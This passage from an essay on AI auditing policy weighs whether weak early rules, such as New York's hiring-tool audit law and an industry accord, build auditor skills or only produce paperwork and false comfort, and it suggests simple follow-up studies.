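Supporters of these arrangements seldom call them adequate. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Supporters argue that even loose early rules create paid work for auditors, who then develop methods, train staff and learn which requirements make no sense. Legislators can tighten the rules later, once enough people are able to follow them.

Some evidence supports the part about skills. Lam and colleagues wrote their detailed criteria because New York's law gave them something to audit, and those criteria are more precise than the law. Desai cites a newer example: the American accountants' institute AICPA and the AI assurance company AIUC have combined an established examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Few firms would pay for that without customers who want a certificate.

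There is much less evidence that the rules themselves improve. After two years of New York's law, the agency responsible for it was still missing most of what the Comptroller's staff could find. The accord gained dates within ten weeks, which is some improvement, but no definition of an auditor. Auditors in the Gujarat trial became more honest, but that followed changes to how they were chosen, paid and checked, not just more years of practice.

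Critics argue that weak rules produce paperwork and false comfort. According to Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. New York's experience supports the critics' pessimism but not quite their complaint about paperwork, since most employers in the student study produced none. The forensic laboratories' validation reports support that complaint better, because they could count as compliant without restricting how anyone used the software.

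False comfort is harder to document because it depends on what readers believe. None of the studies described here measured whether people who read an audit report trusted the product more than the findings justified. Researchers could easily test this by giving half of a group of hospital buyers the auditor's statement about the supermarkets and the other half the integrator's version, then asking everyone whether they would install the system at their own entrance.

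A new class of students could also easily test the defenders' claim in New York by looking up the same 391 employers and counting the reports again. A rise from 18 to 100 would suggest that a weak law can become more effective over time, though someone would still have to find out how many of the other 291 employers were using a tool. If the number were still about 20, after three years and a public rebuke of the agency, it would be hard to keep describing the law as a beginning.
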